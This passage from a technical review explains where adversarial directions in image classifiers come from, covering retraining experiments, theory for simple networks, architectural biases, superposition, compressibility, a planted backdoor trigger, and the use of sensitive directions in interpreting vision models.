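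This seems to conflict with the poor results that Ilyas and colleagues got when they retrained on perturbations from a robust network. Perturbation size may explain the difference. A change of length 0.5 is usually too small to alter a robust network's answer, so it adds little of the target class. A larger change can add enough to fool other networks too. Robust and non-robust features may therefore overlap. For example, the same fur pattern might have a coarse part that survives small changes and a fine part that small changes can destroy.

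Averaging perturbations across networks makes their common content easier to see. Suppose each network's perturbation consists of a shared pattern plus unrelated noise five times as large. Averaging over 100 networks shrinks the noise tenfold, to half the size of the pattern. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) reports that people can identify features in perturbations averaged over many networks. Attacks with a target class tend to add features of that class, while attacks without one tend to mask features of the original. An earlier paper, *Searching for the Essence of Adversarial Perturbations* (2022), also measured how recognisable perturbations are.

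The 2023 paper suggests that recognisable features partly explain the retraining result. This explanation fits random targets well, since even a faint trace of a frog helps when the target class is "frog". It fits shifted targets less well, because the picture already contains a far stronger and equally recognisable object that points to the wrong class. Averaging perturbations across networks also selects what they have in common, so a recognisable average doesn't show that most of any single perturbation is recognisable.

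Universal perturbations provide a related test because one can show them to a network without a photograph. *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations* (Zhang et al., 2020) compared a network's class scores for an image, a universal perturbation and their sum. The scores for the sum correlated much more closely with those for the perturbation than with those for the image. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the perturbation contains the dominant features and that the image acts like noise added to it.

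The correlations show that a universal perturbation produces consistent scores by itself, rather than only disrupting the network's classification of a photograph. But it could have the same effect if the network's architecture made it sensitive to that direction. The scores all come from one network, so they do not show that the perturbation's pattern occurs in real images of the class.

### Features that other training methods ignore

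All of these retraining experiments used supervised learning, in which the network sees a label for every image. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, asked whether non-robust features remain useful when a network first learns without labels. They tried three self-supervised methods:

- Contrastive learning trains a network to give altered copies of the same image similar activations.
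- Masked image modelling trains it to fill in hidden parts of an image.
- Diffusion models learn to remove noise from an image.

They trained networks on robust and non-robust datasets made with the procedure of Ilyas and colleagues. To measure what each network had learned, they fitted a linear classifier to its activations using the labels. They then divided its accuracy by that of the same method trained on natural images, which gives the relative usefulness

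$$RU=\frac{\text{accuracy after training on the constructed images}}{\text{accuracy after training on natural images}} .$$

On Tiny-ImageNet, the non-robust dataset had a relative usefulness of 0.645 with supervised learning but only 0.141 with a diffusion model. The robust dataset scored 0.880 with supervised learning and 0.861 with the diffusion model. With contrastive learning on CIFAR-10, relative usefulness was 0.433 for the non-robust dataset and 0.791 for the robust one. Li and colleagues also found that adversarial examples made for one training method rarely fooled networks trained with another.

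They conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to a training method. They compare these features to a backdoor, a meaningless mark that an attacker adds to training images so that a network will associate it with a class. The comparison is useful but incomplete, because networks trained with labels on non-robust features can recognise clean photographs. A network that learned only a backdoor mark could not, since the mark does not occur in those photographs.

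Self-supervised learning may also fail here because it trains a network to match, complete or restore images, and a faint pattern that predicts the label helps little with any of those tasks. Such a pattern can be real and still be useful only to a network trained to predict those labels. Li and colleagues' example images of non-robust features also started from random noise and still look like noise, so a diffusion model trained on such images may learn little about photographs, even if the images contain class information.

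Their results are stronger evidence against the idea that robustness is a property of features alone. Networks trained on the robust dataset with methods other than supervised learning were hardly robust, and even the supervised network showed limited robustness under stronger attacks. The change in robustness that Ilyas and colleagues obtained by altering the data therefore also depends on the training method.

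### Perturbations as sums of training images

For simple networks, one can calculate what a perturbation contains. Kumano and colleagues consider a network with one hidden layer that separates two classes with labels $y_n=\pm1$. They assume that the training images $x_n$ are nearly perpendicular to each other and that training continues indefinitely. By an earlier theorem, the network then classifies a new image $z$ by the sign of a linear function,

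$$f(z)=\sum_{n=1}^N\lambda_n y_n\,x_n\cdot z ,$$

where every $\lambda_n$ is positive and lies within a known range. The gradient of this function is the same everywhere, so the perturbation of length $\varepsilon$ towards a target label $t$ is

$$\delta=\varepsilon\,t\,\frac{\sum_k\lambda_k y_k x_k}{\big\|\sum_k\lambda_k y_k x_k\big\|_2}.$$

The perturbation is a weighted sum of the training images that adds images from one class and subtracts images from the other. If the weights are equal and the classes are equally common, the sum points along the difference between the class means. Every training image contributes to the perturbation, even though it may look like noise.

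Now train a second network on the perturbed images with labels $t_n$. Under similar conditions, it classifies $z$ by the sign of

$$f_{\text{new}}(z)=\frac{\sum_n\lambda'_n t_n\,x_n\cdot z}{\sum_n\lambda'_n}+\varepsilon\,\frac{f(z)}{\big\|\sum_n\lambda_n y_n x_n\big\|_2},$$

where the $\lambda'_n$ are the second network's own positive weights. The fraction on the left comes from the mislabelled pictures. The rest is the original network's score multiplied by a positive number, so on its own it would reproduce every one of the original network's answers.

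With random targets, the contributions of the mislabelled images mostly cancel, while those of the perturbations add up. For a test image weakly correlated with all the training images, the mislabelled images contribute at most of order $d/N$ and the perturbations contribute of order $d/\sqrt N$, where $d$ is the number of input values and $N$ is the number of training images. With enough training images, the perturbations therefore outweigh the mislabelled images. This may not hold for a test image that closely resembles a few training images, because the wrong labels of those images then matter more.

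The theorem's assumptions are restrictive. It requires the training images to be so close to perpendicular that they must be linearly independent. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 dimensions, so at most 3,072 of them could meet this requirement, but the training set has 50,000. The permitted perturbation size also shrinks as the dataset grows.

Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations*, remove both restrictions by assuming a very wide hidden layer instead. In such a network, each neuron's weights barely change during training. With a simple linear loss and training time $T$, the perturbation of image $x_n$ is parallel to

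$$\frac{T}{N}\sum_{k=1}^N y_k\,\Phi(x_n,x_k)\,x_k+\xi_n .$$

With ordinary ReLU units, $\Phi(x_n,x_k)$ is the probability that a neuron with random starting weights is active for both images. It is larger for similar images, so the training images that most resemble the attacked image contribute most to its perturbation. The remainder $\xi_n$ comes largely from the starting weights, like the leftover sensitivity that Melamed and colleagues analysed. The length of $\xi_n$ stays roughly constant, while the length of the sum can grow in proportion to $T\sqrt d$. Longer training and larger images therefore make the perturbation depend more on the data.

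The second network provably agrees with the first on an image if simplified versions of both networks' scores are large enough and have the same sign. The same-sign condition assumes much of the conclusion, but Kumano and colleagues show that it holds when the test image is consistently correlated with the training images, each multiplied by its label. The proof also needs a width that grows at least with the square of the input dimension $d$, which for CIFAR-10 is about 9.4 million neurons before constant factors. In experiments with artificial data of up to 100 dimensions, about 100 neurons were enough.

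Both theorems concern agreement between two networks, not accuracy. The difference matters because perturbations can pass on labels that a network has merely memorised. In one experiment in their earlier paper, Kumano and colleagues trained a network on random noise images with random labels, so it had nothing general to learn. A second network trained on perturbed noise still recovered up to 99% of the original labels, without having seen the images they belonged to. For real photographs, only accuracy on unseen images, which Ilyas and colleagues measured, shows that the perturbations carry more general information.

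For these simple networks, then, adversarial directions contain only information from the labelled data and what remains of the starting weights. Some of this information is missing from the principal components, because reversing some of the labels would change the weighted sum but leave the covariance matrix unchanged. How the labels weight the training images matters more than the fact that the sum lies in their span, since 50,000 photographs can span the whole input space.

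The theory accounts less well for the fine, noisy perturbations of deep networks. In the theory, perturbations roughly follow the difference between the class means, but deep networks also respond to faint patterns that differ much less between classes. Kumano and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis covers only low-level features (the training images themselves), not the more abstract features that deep networks compute from them. Classifiers can also learn from fine detail in unperturbed images. In an experiment that Engstrom and colleagues discuss, Dan Hendrycks and Justin Gilmer trained networks on only the high-frequency part of images, which looks meaningless to people, and the networks still learned to classify them.

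## Controlled experiments on the causes of adversarial directions

The retraining experiments show that adversarial perturbations can carry class information, but nobody knows beforehand which patterns in photographs contain that information. Some researchers therefore construct the data, the architecture or the weights themselves, so they know where a sensitive direction came from.

### Moving the class information

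In *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020) generated 10,000 points in 100 dimensions. One direction, $u_1$, separated the two classes perfectly, and the other 99 contained only noise. They rotated the data at random so that $u_1$ did not align with any single input coordinate, then trained a network with ten hidden layers. They measured the distance to the decision boundary within various subspaces by restricting DeepFool to each one.

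| Directions available to the attack | Median distance to the boundary |
|---|---|
| $u_1$ only | 2.5 |
| All 99 directions perpendicular to $u_1$ | 12.4 |
| Three random directions | 27.9 |
| Three random directions perpendicular to $u_1$ | 102.0 |

If the network were linear, the first two distances would put its adversarial direction about 11 degrees from $u_1$, so the network had largely learned the planted feature. The last two rows show that a poor choice of directions can easily hide such a feature. Three random directions overlap only slightly with $u_1$, but that overlap brings the boundary almost four times closer.

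The points in this dataset also varied most along $u_1$, which made it the first principal component, so the dataset can't separate class information from variance. A second dataset separates the two. Its classes sat at $+\varepsilon$ and $-\varepsilon$ along $u_1$. Along another direction, $u_2$, the points formed 12 groups spaced 10 units apart, with the classes alternating from one group to the next. Either direction alone was enough to classify every point, and the other 98 directions contained noise with a variance of 1.

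When $\varepsilon$ was below 0.2, the network used the alternating groups and was almost insensitive along $u_1$. Above 0.5, it switched abruptly to using $u_1$ alone. At $\varepsilon=0.6$, the data's variance was only 0.36 along $u_1$, the lowest of all 100 directions, and about 1,190 along $u_2$. So the network's adversarial direction was close to the last principal component, and it ignored the first. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues suggest that training favours solutions in which straight lines can connect points of the same class without crossing a decision boundary.

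The experiments on real images used the discrete cosine transform, which writes an image as a sum of waves from coarse (low frequency) to fine (high frequency). On MNIST and ImageNet, the decision boundary was close along low frequencies and far away along high ones. On CIFAR-10, the distances were more even. When new networks were trained with the low and high frequencies swapped in every image, the short distances on MNIST and ImageNet moved to the high frequencies, though the new pattern was not an exact mirror image of the old one. A fixed preference of the architecture therefore can't explain the original pattern. Variance still could, because photographs vary most at low frequencies and the swap moved that variance along with the class information.

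They also removed chosen frequencies from the training images. A network trained on CIFAR-10 images filtered to keep only the lowest quarter of their frequency components became insensitive to high frequencies, but it still classified 89.67% of ordinary test images correctly, about three percentage points less than usual. A network already trained on the original images changed in the same way after a few extra epochs on the filtered ones.

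This seems to conflict with Melamed and colleagues' theorem that sensitivity outside the subspace of the training images remains after training. Convolution may explain the difference. A small convolutional filter covers only one patch of the image at a time, and patches of a filtered image can still vary in every direction, so training can change all of the filter's weights.

Small changes to the training images can also remove sensitivity in directions that the changes hardly touch. During adversarial training on CIFAR-10, the perturbations lay almost entirely in the low frequencies, but the distance to the boundary grew most in the high ones. In another test, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues replaced 100 training images with versions perturbed by DeepFool and fine-tuned the network. Test accuracy stayed at 90%. The boundary moved much farther from those 100 images along their original perturbations,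 but changed far less around other images. The adversarial direction at a training image can therefore depend on that image's exact position, which is a reason to prefer directions that many images share.

### Preferences built into the architecture

The same group looked for the architecture's own contribution in *Neural Anisotropy Directions* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2020). They gave convolutional networks a task that suits logistic regression. Each 32-by-32 grey-scale image was

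$$x=\varepsilon\,y\,v+w,$$

where $y=\pm1$ is the label, $v$ is one chosen direction and $w$ is noise perpendicular to $v$. With $\varepsilon=1$ and a noise standard deviation of 3, $v$ is the last principal component, but it separates the classes perfectly.

They trained networks on many versions of this task, each with a different wave as $v$. Nearly all the networks fitted their training images, but test accuracy depended heavily on the wave. DenseNet, a large modern classifier, generalised for only a few waves and did worse than logistic regression. The differences between waves came mainly from pooling, the step in which a network shrinks its activation maps by combining neighbouring values. Networks without pooling layers had similar accuracy across frequencies.

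Training a network for every possible direction would take too long, so they found a way to calculate the preferred directions from untrained networks. They use the eigenvectors of

$$G_0=\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\nabla f_\theta(x)\,\nabla f_\theta(x)^\top\big],$$

which has the same form as the average gradient outer product, except that the average runs over random starting weights $\theta$ instead of over images. The reasoning is that few settings of the weights make the output change much along a direction with a small eigenvalue. For any threshold $\eta$,

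$$P\big((v\cdot\nabla f_\theta)^2\ge\eta\big)\le\frac{v^\top G_0\,v}{\eta},$$

so a network rarely starts out able to separate classes along such a direction. In a simplified linear network with pooling, the eigenvalues are proportional to $m^2$, where $m$ is the strength with which the pooling filter passes each frequency.

The eigenvectors, which Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues call neural anisotropy directions, differed between architectures. When the researchers used these directions as $v$, test accuracy fell steadily from the first direction to the last, whereas it had not fallen steadily from low to high frequencies.

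Two experiments on CIFAR-10 show that the preference also matters for photographs. In the first, a ResNet-18 was trained on images that each contained a faint pattern revealing their class, then tested on unaltered images. The pattern lay along either the first or the last anisotropy directions and was equally predictive in both cases. When it lay along the first directions, test accuracy was very low, because the network had relied on the pattern and ignored most of the real features. When it lay along the last directions, the network learned the real features almost as if the pattern were absent.

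In the second experiment, they reversed the order of the image's coordinates in this basis. This preserves all the information and every distance between images, and it transforms the principal components in the same way. Networks still fitted the training images but made many more errors on test images, so variance and class information together do not determine what a network learns. Two networks with the same architecture have the same anisotropy directions, so an adversarial direction they share could also reflect a shared bias toward certain directions.

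### Networks with random weights

An untrained network can have adversarial examples as well as preferred directions. In *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), Daniely and Shacham consider networks with random weights whose layers get narrower with depth. They prove that for most such networks and most inputs $x$ with $d$ values, a perturbation whose length is of order

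$$\frac{\|x\|_2}{\sqrt d}$$

changes the answer, up to logarithmic factors, and that gradient methods can find it.

A linear function $f(x)=w\cdot x$ gives the same formula. If the weights are random with variance $1/d$, the output is typically about $\|x\|_2/\sqrt d$ and the gradient $w$ has length about 1. The distance to the boundary is the output divided by the gradient's length, so it is also about $\|x\|_2/\sqrt d$. This is about 1.8% of the image's length for CIFAR-10 and 0.26% for an ImageNet image with 150,528 values. DeepFool's average for the trained GoogLeNet was 0.19%, so an untrained function with the same input size could be almost as easy to fool.

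Later proofs relaxed the condition on the layers. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues did so for two-layer networks, according to *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (2021), which covers any fixed depth, provided that no layer is vastly wider than another. Its proof works because a random network is very close to linear within a relatively large ball around the input, even though the slope of each ReLU unit changes abruptly.

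Melamed and colleagues point out that these proofs don't explain why trained networks remain vulnerable, since training could in principle have removed these directions.

### A direction added by hand

Tanay and colleagues added adversarial directions to a network that had already finished training. Their method expresses the weight matrix $W$ of the first layer in terms of principal components on both sides:

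$$W^\star=P_f^\top W P_e .$$

The columns of $P_e$ are the principal components of the images, and those of $P_f$ are the principal components of the layer's outputs. The entry of $W^\star$ in the first row and last column determines how strongly the least variable image component affects the most variable output component. If this entry is set to a large number $k$, a step of length $\varepsilon$ along that image component moves the output by $k\varepsilon$. Real images barely vary along that component, so the large entry hardly changes their outputs.

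In a four-layer network for SVHN house numbers, they linked 32 pairs of components in this way, with $k=40$ for the first pair. Test accuracy stayed at 92.0%, but the median length of the perturbations needed to fool the network with high confidence fell by a factor of about 22, from 1.5 to 0.067.

These directions do not count as learned features, because they match no major mode of variation in the data and add nothing to accuracy. Two kinds of evidence could still make them look like features. First, a perturbation along one of them strongly changes the main components of the hidden layer, which the later layers use, so someone looking only at activations would see what seems to be a meaningful pattern. Second, the match between weights and gradients that Radhakrishnan and colleagues propose would not distinguish them from learned features, because the edit makes the first layer amplify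 these directions and the gradients of the output grow along them too.

Tanay and colleagues also planted a direction through the training data. They took a picture of an apple and kept only its projection onto the CIFAR-10 components that account for the last 0.5% of the variance. This left a pattern too faint to notice when added to a photograph. They added it to some training images, gave those images a fixed target label, and trained a large convolutional network. With half the images altered, accuracy on clean images averaged 94.9%, compared with 95.2% for a network trained on clean data. The pattern was still highly effective when only one image in a thousand contained it, but lost much of its effect at one in ten thousand. Convolutional networks can therefore learn directions of very low variance from few examples, if the pattern predicts a label.

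### Features that share dimensions

Superposition, the storage of more features than a layer has dimensions, could create adversarial directions in another way. Suppose that a layer represents each feature $i$ by a unit vector $v_i$ and has activations $h=\sum_i a_i v_i$, where $a_i$ is the strength of the feature. A later layer that reads feature $j$ along its own vector gets

$$v_j\cdot h=a_j+\sum_{i\ne j}a_i\,(v_j\cdot v_i).$$

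The sum on the right is interference. It is zero if the vectors are perpendicular, but at most two perpendicular vectors fit in two dimensions.

Suppose a network stores three features in two dimensions and chooses the class with the largest readout. If the features are unit vectors 120 degrees apart, the dot product of any two is $-\tfrac12$, and the readout for feature $j$ is $\tfrac32a_j-\tfrac12(a_1+a_2+a_3)$. The second term is the same for all three features, so the largest feature always has the largest readout and superposition does no harm.

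Adding a little of feature 3 to an input from class 1 has a different effect in an uneven arrangement, such as $v_1=(1,0)$, $v_2=(0,1)$ and $v_3=(-0.8,0.6)$.

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original strength | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Original readout | 0.60 | 0.50 | −0.18 |
| Strength after the change | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Readout after the change | 0.52 | 0.56 | −0.08 |

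Feature 1 is still the strongest, but the network now predicts class 2. Feature 3 caused the error, although it is irrelevant to whether feature 1 or feature 2 is stronger.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, derive the best attack for linear networks of this kind. If $W_e$ maps the input to the layer and $w_j$ is the vector that reads class $j$, the perturbation of a given length that does most to raise class $k$ over class $j$ is

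$$\delta\propto W_e^\top(w_k-w_j).$$

In the example, this gives $\delta\propto(-1,\,1,\,1.4)$. The irrelevant third feature accounts for about half of its squared length, and the boundary is 0.050 away, compared with 0.071 without interference. A picture of this adversarial direction would show a pattern that the network has learned but that is not evidence for either class.

The triangle also shows when such errors are unavoidable. Choosing the largest of $k$ features depends on $k-1$ independent differences between them. A linear layer with fewer than $k-1$ dimensions cannot preserve all these differences, so some of its boundaries must be in the wrong place.

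Stevinson and colleagues tested this with small linear networks that compress the evidence for $k$ classes into $m$ dimensions. The true class is the one with the most evidence in the input, so they could recompute it after every perturbation and count only real errors. Attacks found by projected gradient descent had an average cosine similarity of 0.97 with the direction the formula predicts for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30. Random directions had a similarity of zero. When the networks had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.

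They then changed how the inputs were correlated and measured how often attacks transferred between networks with different starting weights.

| Correlations among the inputs | Arrangement of the feature vectors | Transfer |
|---|---|---|
| None | Varied from network to network | 5% |
| In pairs | Partly fixed | 33% |
| Across all classes | Nearly identical, apart from rotation | 98% |

Features that often occur together are arranged so that they interfere less, and strong correlations leave few possible arrangements. Two networks with the same arrangement have the same weaknesses, so adversarial examples can transfer between them. Similar architectures can also cause transfer, so transfer alone is weak evidence that adversarial examples rely on useful features.

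To study photographs, Stevinson and colleagues put a narrow layer just before the output of vision transformers, networks that divide an image into patches and process them together. For each attack, they compared the change in each uninvolved class's score with the change predicted from the class vectors alone. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 when the layer had 2 dimensions and 0.16 when it had 10. On CIFAR-100, it fell from 0.61 with 20 dimensions to 0.34 with 100. In networks without a narrow layer, the correlation also rose, from 0.14 to 0.79, as stronger weight decay (a penalty on squared weights) reduced the number of components that held 95% of the variance from 29 to 6.

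Part of this correlation follows from the chain rule. Let $J$ be the Jacobian of the narrow layer with respect to the image. A small attack from class $s$ to class $t$ along the gradient changes the score of class $c$ by an amount proportional to

$$w_c^\top JJ^\top(w_t-w_s),\qquad\text{while the prediction is}\qquad w_c^\top(w_t-w_s).$$

The two agree whenever $JJ^\top$ is close to a multiple of the identity matrix, and they can differ less when all ten class vectors lie in a plane. The result shows that the class vectors predict an attack's side effects, but not how much of a vision transformer's vulnerability comes from interference. The narrowest layer also lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 89.3% to 58.7%. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, but not that it is necessary.

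Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, propose that superposition may be the primary cause of adversarial examples. In toy models, they found that changing the amount of superposition changed robustness, and that adversarial training changed the amount of superposition. In ResNet18, they tested only the effect of adversarial training on superposition. That result fits their hypothesis, but it would also fit if adversarial training changed superposition and robustness independently. A direct test would change superposition in a full-size classifier without changing the training images, then measure robustness.

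### Weights concentrated in a few directions

A training penalty can also create adversarial directions that many images share. Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues (2025), in *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, studied networks that are easy to compress because a few neurons or a few singular values dominate each weight matrix. If a matrix has 100 singular values of 1, their squares add up to 100. If only four equal singular values make up that sum, each is 5, and the matrix amplifies a step along any of the four corresponding input directions five times as much as before.

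In a network with one hidden layer trained on MNIST, Barsbey and colleagues kept this total fixed and increased a penalty that favours a few large singular values. Accuracy under attack fell sharply, and the perturbations lay more along the dominant singular directions and moved the hidden activations farther. The pattern also appeared in convolutional networks and vision transformers, and adversarial training did not remove it.

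In one series of networks, a training penalty made the weights more compressible while their overall size stayed fixed. In another, the overall size increased without that penalty. Both changes made ordinary attacks more effective, but only compressibility made the networks vulnerable to universal perturbations. Since the images and labels were the same throughout, the training penalty affects how many adversarial directions dominate, and a small number need not mean that the dataset has only a few important features.

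### A planted trigger

A backdoor attack provides a feature whose exact form is known. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, analyse two Gaussian classes with within-class covariance $\Sigma$. An attacker adds a pattern $\alpha v$, called the trigger, to a fraction $\pi$ of the training points in one class and gives them the other label. The model is a single neuron with a quadratic term:

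$$f(x)=w\cdot x+\tfrac{\beta}{2}(u\cdot x)^2+c .$$

One might expect the best feature direction $u$ to be the trigger $v$ itself. But among directions with the same amount of within-class noise, the one that responds most strongly to the trigger is

$$u^\star\propto\Sigma^{-1}v ,$$

which has the same form as the weights $\Sigma^{-1}\Delta$ of the best linear classifier. In the earlier two-pixel example, each pixel has a within-class variance of 50.5, and their covariance is 49.5. A trigger that brightens only the first pixel gives $u^\star\propto(50.5,-49.5)$. This direction is 44 degrees from the trigger, because it subtracts the shared brightness, as the best classifier does. Somebody who displayed the learned direction as a picture would see two pixels of opposite sign, although the attacker changed only one.

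Seddik and Seddik prove that learning this feature lets the attack succeed with a weaker trigger when few examples are altered. As $\pi$ shrinks, the trigger strength needed to keep the same success rate grows as $\pi^{-1/2}$ for a linear model, but only as $\pi^{-1/4}$ for a model that uses $u^\star$. With a hundredth as many altered examples, the trigger must be 10 times as strong for the linear model and about 3.2 times as strong for the model that uses $u^\star$. Accuracy on clean data is unchanged to first order in $\pi$.

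The theory fixes $u$ at $u^\star$ instead of deriving it from training. When Seddik and Seddik trained all the parameters by gradient descent, the learned direction's overlap with the trigger was 0.6 to 0.95 of the maximum. Their main tests on image datasets can't show whether a model learns $\Sigma^{-1}v$ or $v$, because the trigger was the first within-class principal component, for which the two directions coincide. They also drew the data for these tests from Gaussians fitted to the images.

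Their formulas imply that if the trigger is a principal component, the required strength is proportional to the standard deviation of the data along it. Low-variance triggers should therefore need the least strength. The paper's text states the opposite, but the formula is consistent with the faint apple pattern that Tanay and colleagues planted.

The model also shows how gradients can miss a feature. The quadratic term contributes $\beta(u\cdot x)\,u$ to the input gradient, so its contribution is proportional to how much of the pattern the image already contains. On clean images that amount is small and its sign varies, so the gradient has only a small component along $u$, even in a network that reliably detects the trigger. Finding $u$ would require larger steps or gradients computed on triggered images.

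### Controls for claims about learned features

Each of these experiments produced sensitive directions with a different known cause, so anyone claiming that a direction reflects a feature learned from data has to rule out the other causes. The controls below would rule out most of them.

| Other explanation | Control | Expected result for a learned feature |
|---|---|---|
| The architecture favours the direction | Average the gradients of many untrained copies of the network | The direction ranks much higher after training |
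| The direction follows variance, not class information | Retrain on the same images with shuffled labels | The direction loses its high rank |
| The network is sensitive to a pattern that real images lack | Swap the pattern between clean images of different classes | Accuracy falls |
| Features interfere inside the network | Train a new network on the perturbations alone and test it on clean images | Accuracy is above chance |
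| A training penalty concentrated the weights | Retrain with several strengths of the penalty | The direction remains, though its rank may change |

Swapping a pattern is safer than deleting it, because deletion, like projection, produces images unlike those the network was trained on. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues found that a network trained on ordinary CIFAR-10 images classified only 27.45% of images correctly with their high frequencies removed, yet a network trained on the filtered images was almost as accurate as usual. Swapping keeps each image's frequencies closer to those of real photographs.

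Researchers can test the method by adding a known pattern to the training images of one class, training a network, and checking whether the method finds the pattern. If the network has learned the pattern but the method misses it, then the method's failure to find features in ordinary photographs is weak evidence that there are none. They should compare the method's output with the pattern multiplied by the inverse covariance of the images, because a network that detects the pattern well may have a sensitive direction that looks quite different from the pattern.

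## Uses in interpreting vision models

Researchers used sensitive directions to explain classifiers long before attacks on deep networks made such directions well known. In *Discriminative Direction for Kernel Classifiers* (2001), Golland studied how the shape of the hippocampus, a brain structure, differs between people with schizophrenia and healthy people. A classifier trained on outlines from brain scans labels each shape but does not describe the difference, so Golland computed the small change that would make a given shape look more like one from the other group.

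### The discriminative direction

The classifier was a support vector machine with a kernel, a function that measures the similarity of two inputs. It behaves like a linear classifier in a higher-dimensional space, where each input $x$ has a corresponding point $\Phi(x)$. The score depends only on the position of $\Phi(x)$ along a weight vector $w$, so an ideal change would move $\Phi(x)$ along $w$ and nowhere else. Usually no change to the input does exactly that. Golland looked for the change $\delta$ of fixed length that causes the least sideways movement:

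$$\min_{\|\delta\|_2=\varepsilon}\ \delta^\top\left(H(x)-\frac{\nabla f(x)\,\nabla f(x)^\top}{\|w\|_2^2}\right)\delta .$$

Here $\delta^\top H(x)\,\delta$ is the squared distance that $\Phi(x)$ moves, and the second term subtracts the part of the movement along $w$. The solution, which Golland calls the discriminative direction, is the eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue.

If all steps of the same length move $\Phi(x)$ equally far, the discriminative direction is the input gradient. This holds for linear classifiers and for Gaussian kernels, which depend only on the distance between two inputs. With a quadratic kernel, a step along $x$ causes extra irrelevant movement of $\Phi(x)$, so the discriminative direction differs from the gradient.

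Golland used a Gaussian kernel, for which the gradient is a weighted sum of the differences between the shape and the training shapes. This sum tends to be a smooth deformation, which probably helps make it readable. Most of the deformation was in the bulbous "head" of the hippocampus. It was nearly the same for the first five examples near the boundary from each group, but with opposite signs for the two groups.

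Golland contrasts the discriminative direction with the usual way of displaying principal components, which starts from an average example and changes one component at a time. That method shows how shapes vary, while the discriminative direction shows which variation the classifier uses to separate the groups.

### Why perturbations of ordinary networks look like noise

*Explaining Classifiers using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball* (Elliott, Law and Russell, 2019) starts from counterfactual explanations, which describe the smallest change that would alter a decision. For example, a bank might tell an applicant that an income of £45,000 instead of £30,000 would have secured the loan. By this definition, the smallest adversarial perturbation is already an explanation. For deep image classifiers, though, the results are disappointing, because the smallest change that stops a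 network from classifying a picture as a bird usually alters pixels all over the picture, not just those showing the bird.

Part of the reason is that the effects of small changes add up over many inputs, as Goodfellow and colleagues described, and faint changes to the background add to that sum too. Another reason is that a good classifier can give large weight to low-variance patterns, which in photographs are mostly fine detail.

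Elliott and colleagues point to a further cause, which is that small changes grow as they pass through the layers. A change that grows by a factor of 1.5 in each of 16 layers ends up more than 650 times as large. In *The Anatomy of Adversarial Attacks*, Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues (2024) observed a related effect when they compared activations in five ImageNet classifiers before and after attacks. The similarity between the two sets of activations fell increasingly fast with depth. In the last layers they tested in ResNet50 and MobileNet, the cosine similarity was close to 0.2 for two strong attacks.

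As the retraining experiments showed, a perturbation that looks like noise may still contain class information, so it can accurately reflect what the network uses even when people can't interpret it. Researchers can make the perturbation easier to interpret by changing the network or restricting the perturbation, but the result may then reflect these changes more than the original network.

### Gradients of adversarially trained networks

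Adversarially trained networks often have perceptually aligned gradients, which are input gradients in which people can recognise parts of objects. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) studied the larger changes produced by following such gradients for many steps. They compared ordinary and adversarially trained ResNet-50 networks, using the activations of the last hidden layer.

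One experiment altered a source image until its activations matched those of an unrelated target image, as Ilyas and colleagues did to build their robust and non-robust datasets. With the ordinary network, the result usually still looked like the source, but with the adversarially trained network it looked like the target, even when the source was random noise or the target belonged to a class absent from training. Matching activations in the adversarially trained network also required a much larger change to the image than any perturbation used in its training.

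Another experiment involved changing an image to increase a single unit's activation. With the adversarially trained network, this produced the same recognisable pattern, such as stripes, from different starting images. The pattern also appeared in the unaltered test images that activated the unit most strongly, which is evidence that it was not an artefact of the method. The results for the ordinary network were mostly meaningless to people.

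Engstrom and colleagues explain the difference by treating adversarial training as a prior, an assumption built into learning. People ignore small perturbations, so a network that must also ignore them has to rely on features more like those people use. The linear theory suggests a simpler, partial explanation, which is that adversarial training shifts weight towards high-variance components, and these are smoother in photographs. That would explain why the gradients look less noisy, but not why they look like particular objects.

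*Proper Network Interpretability Helps Adversarial Robustness in Classification* (2020) trains networks so that adversarial perturbations do not greatly change the explanations of their decisions. Maximising an activation in these networks produced texture-like patterns similar to those from adversarially trained networks, whatever the starting image. Because this method also makes networks robust, the result fits the idea that robustness itself produces readable features.

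Pictures made from an adversarially trained network describe that network, which is not the one a researcher originally wanted to explain. Engstrom and colleagues criticise visualisation methods that favour natural-looking images, because the model's effect on the picture is hard to separate from the effect of that preference. Adversarial training avoids this problem by putting the preference into the network, so the picture is faithful to that network. But an ordinary classifier may get its higher accuracy from features that adversarial training removes.

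### Penalising changes inside the network

Elliott and colleagues keep the original network and restrict the perturbation. Let $M(x')$ be the original class's score minus the highest other score, which is negative once the label has changed. They look for the image $x'$ that minimises

$$\big(M(x')-T\big)^2+\lambda'\sum_{l}\|C^{(l)}(x')-C^{(l)}(x)\|_2^2+\lambda\|x'-x\|_2^2 ,$$

where $T$ is a negative target and $C^{(l)}$ gives the activations of layer $l$. The middle term penalises changes to the hidden layers, so the search avoids perturbations that grow rapidly inside the network. The perturbations remain imperceptible, but they lie more on the object and less on the background.

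A linear approximation shows what the penalty does. If $g$ is the gradient of $M$ and $J_l$ is the Jacobian of layer $l$, the best perturbation is

$$\delta\ \propto\ -\Big(\lambda I+\lambda'\sum_l J_l^\top J_l\Big)^{-1}g .$$

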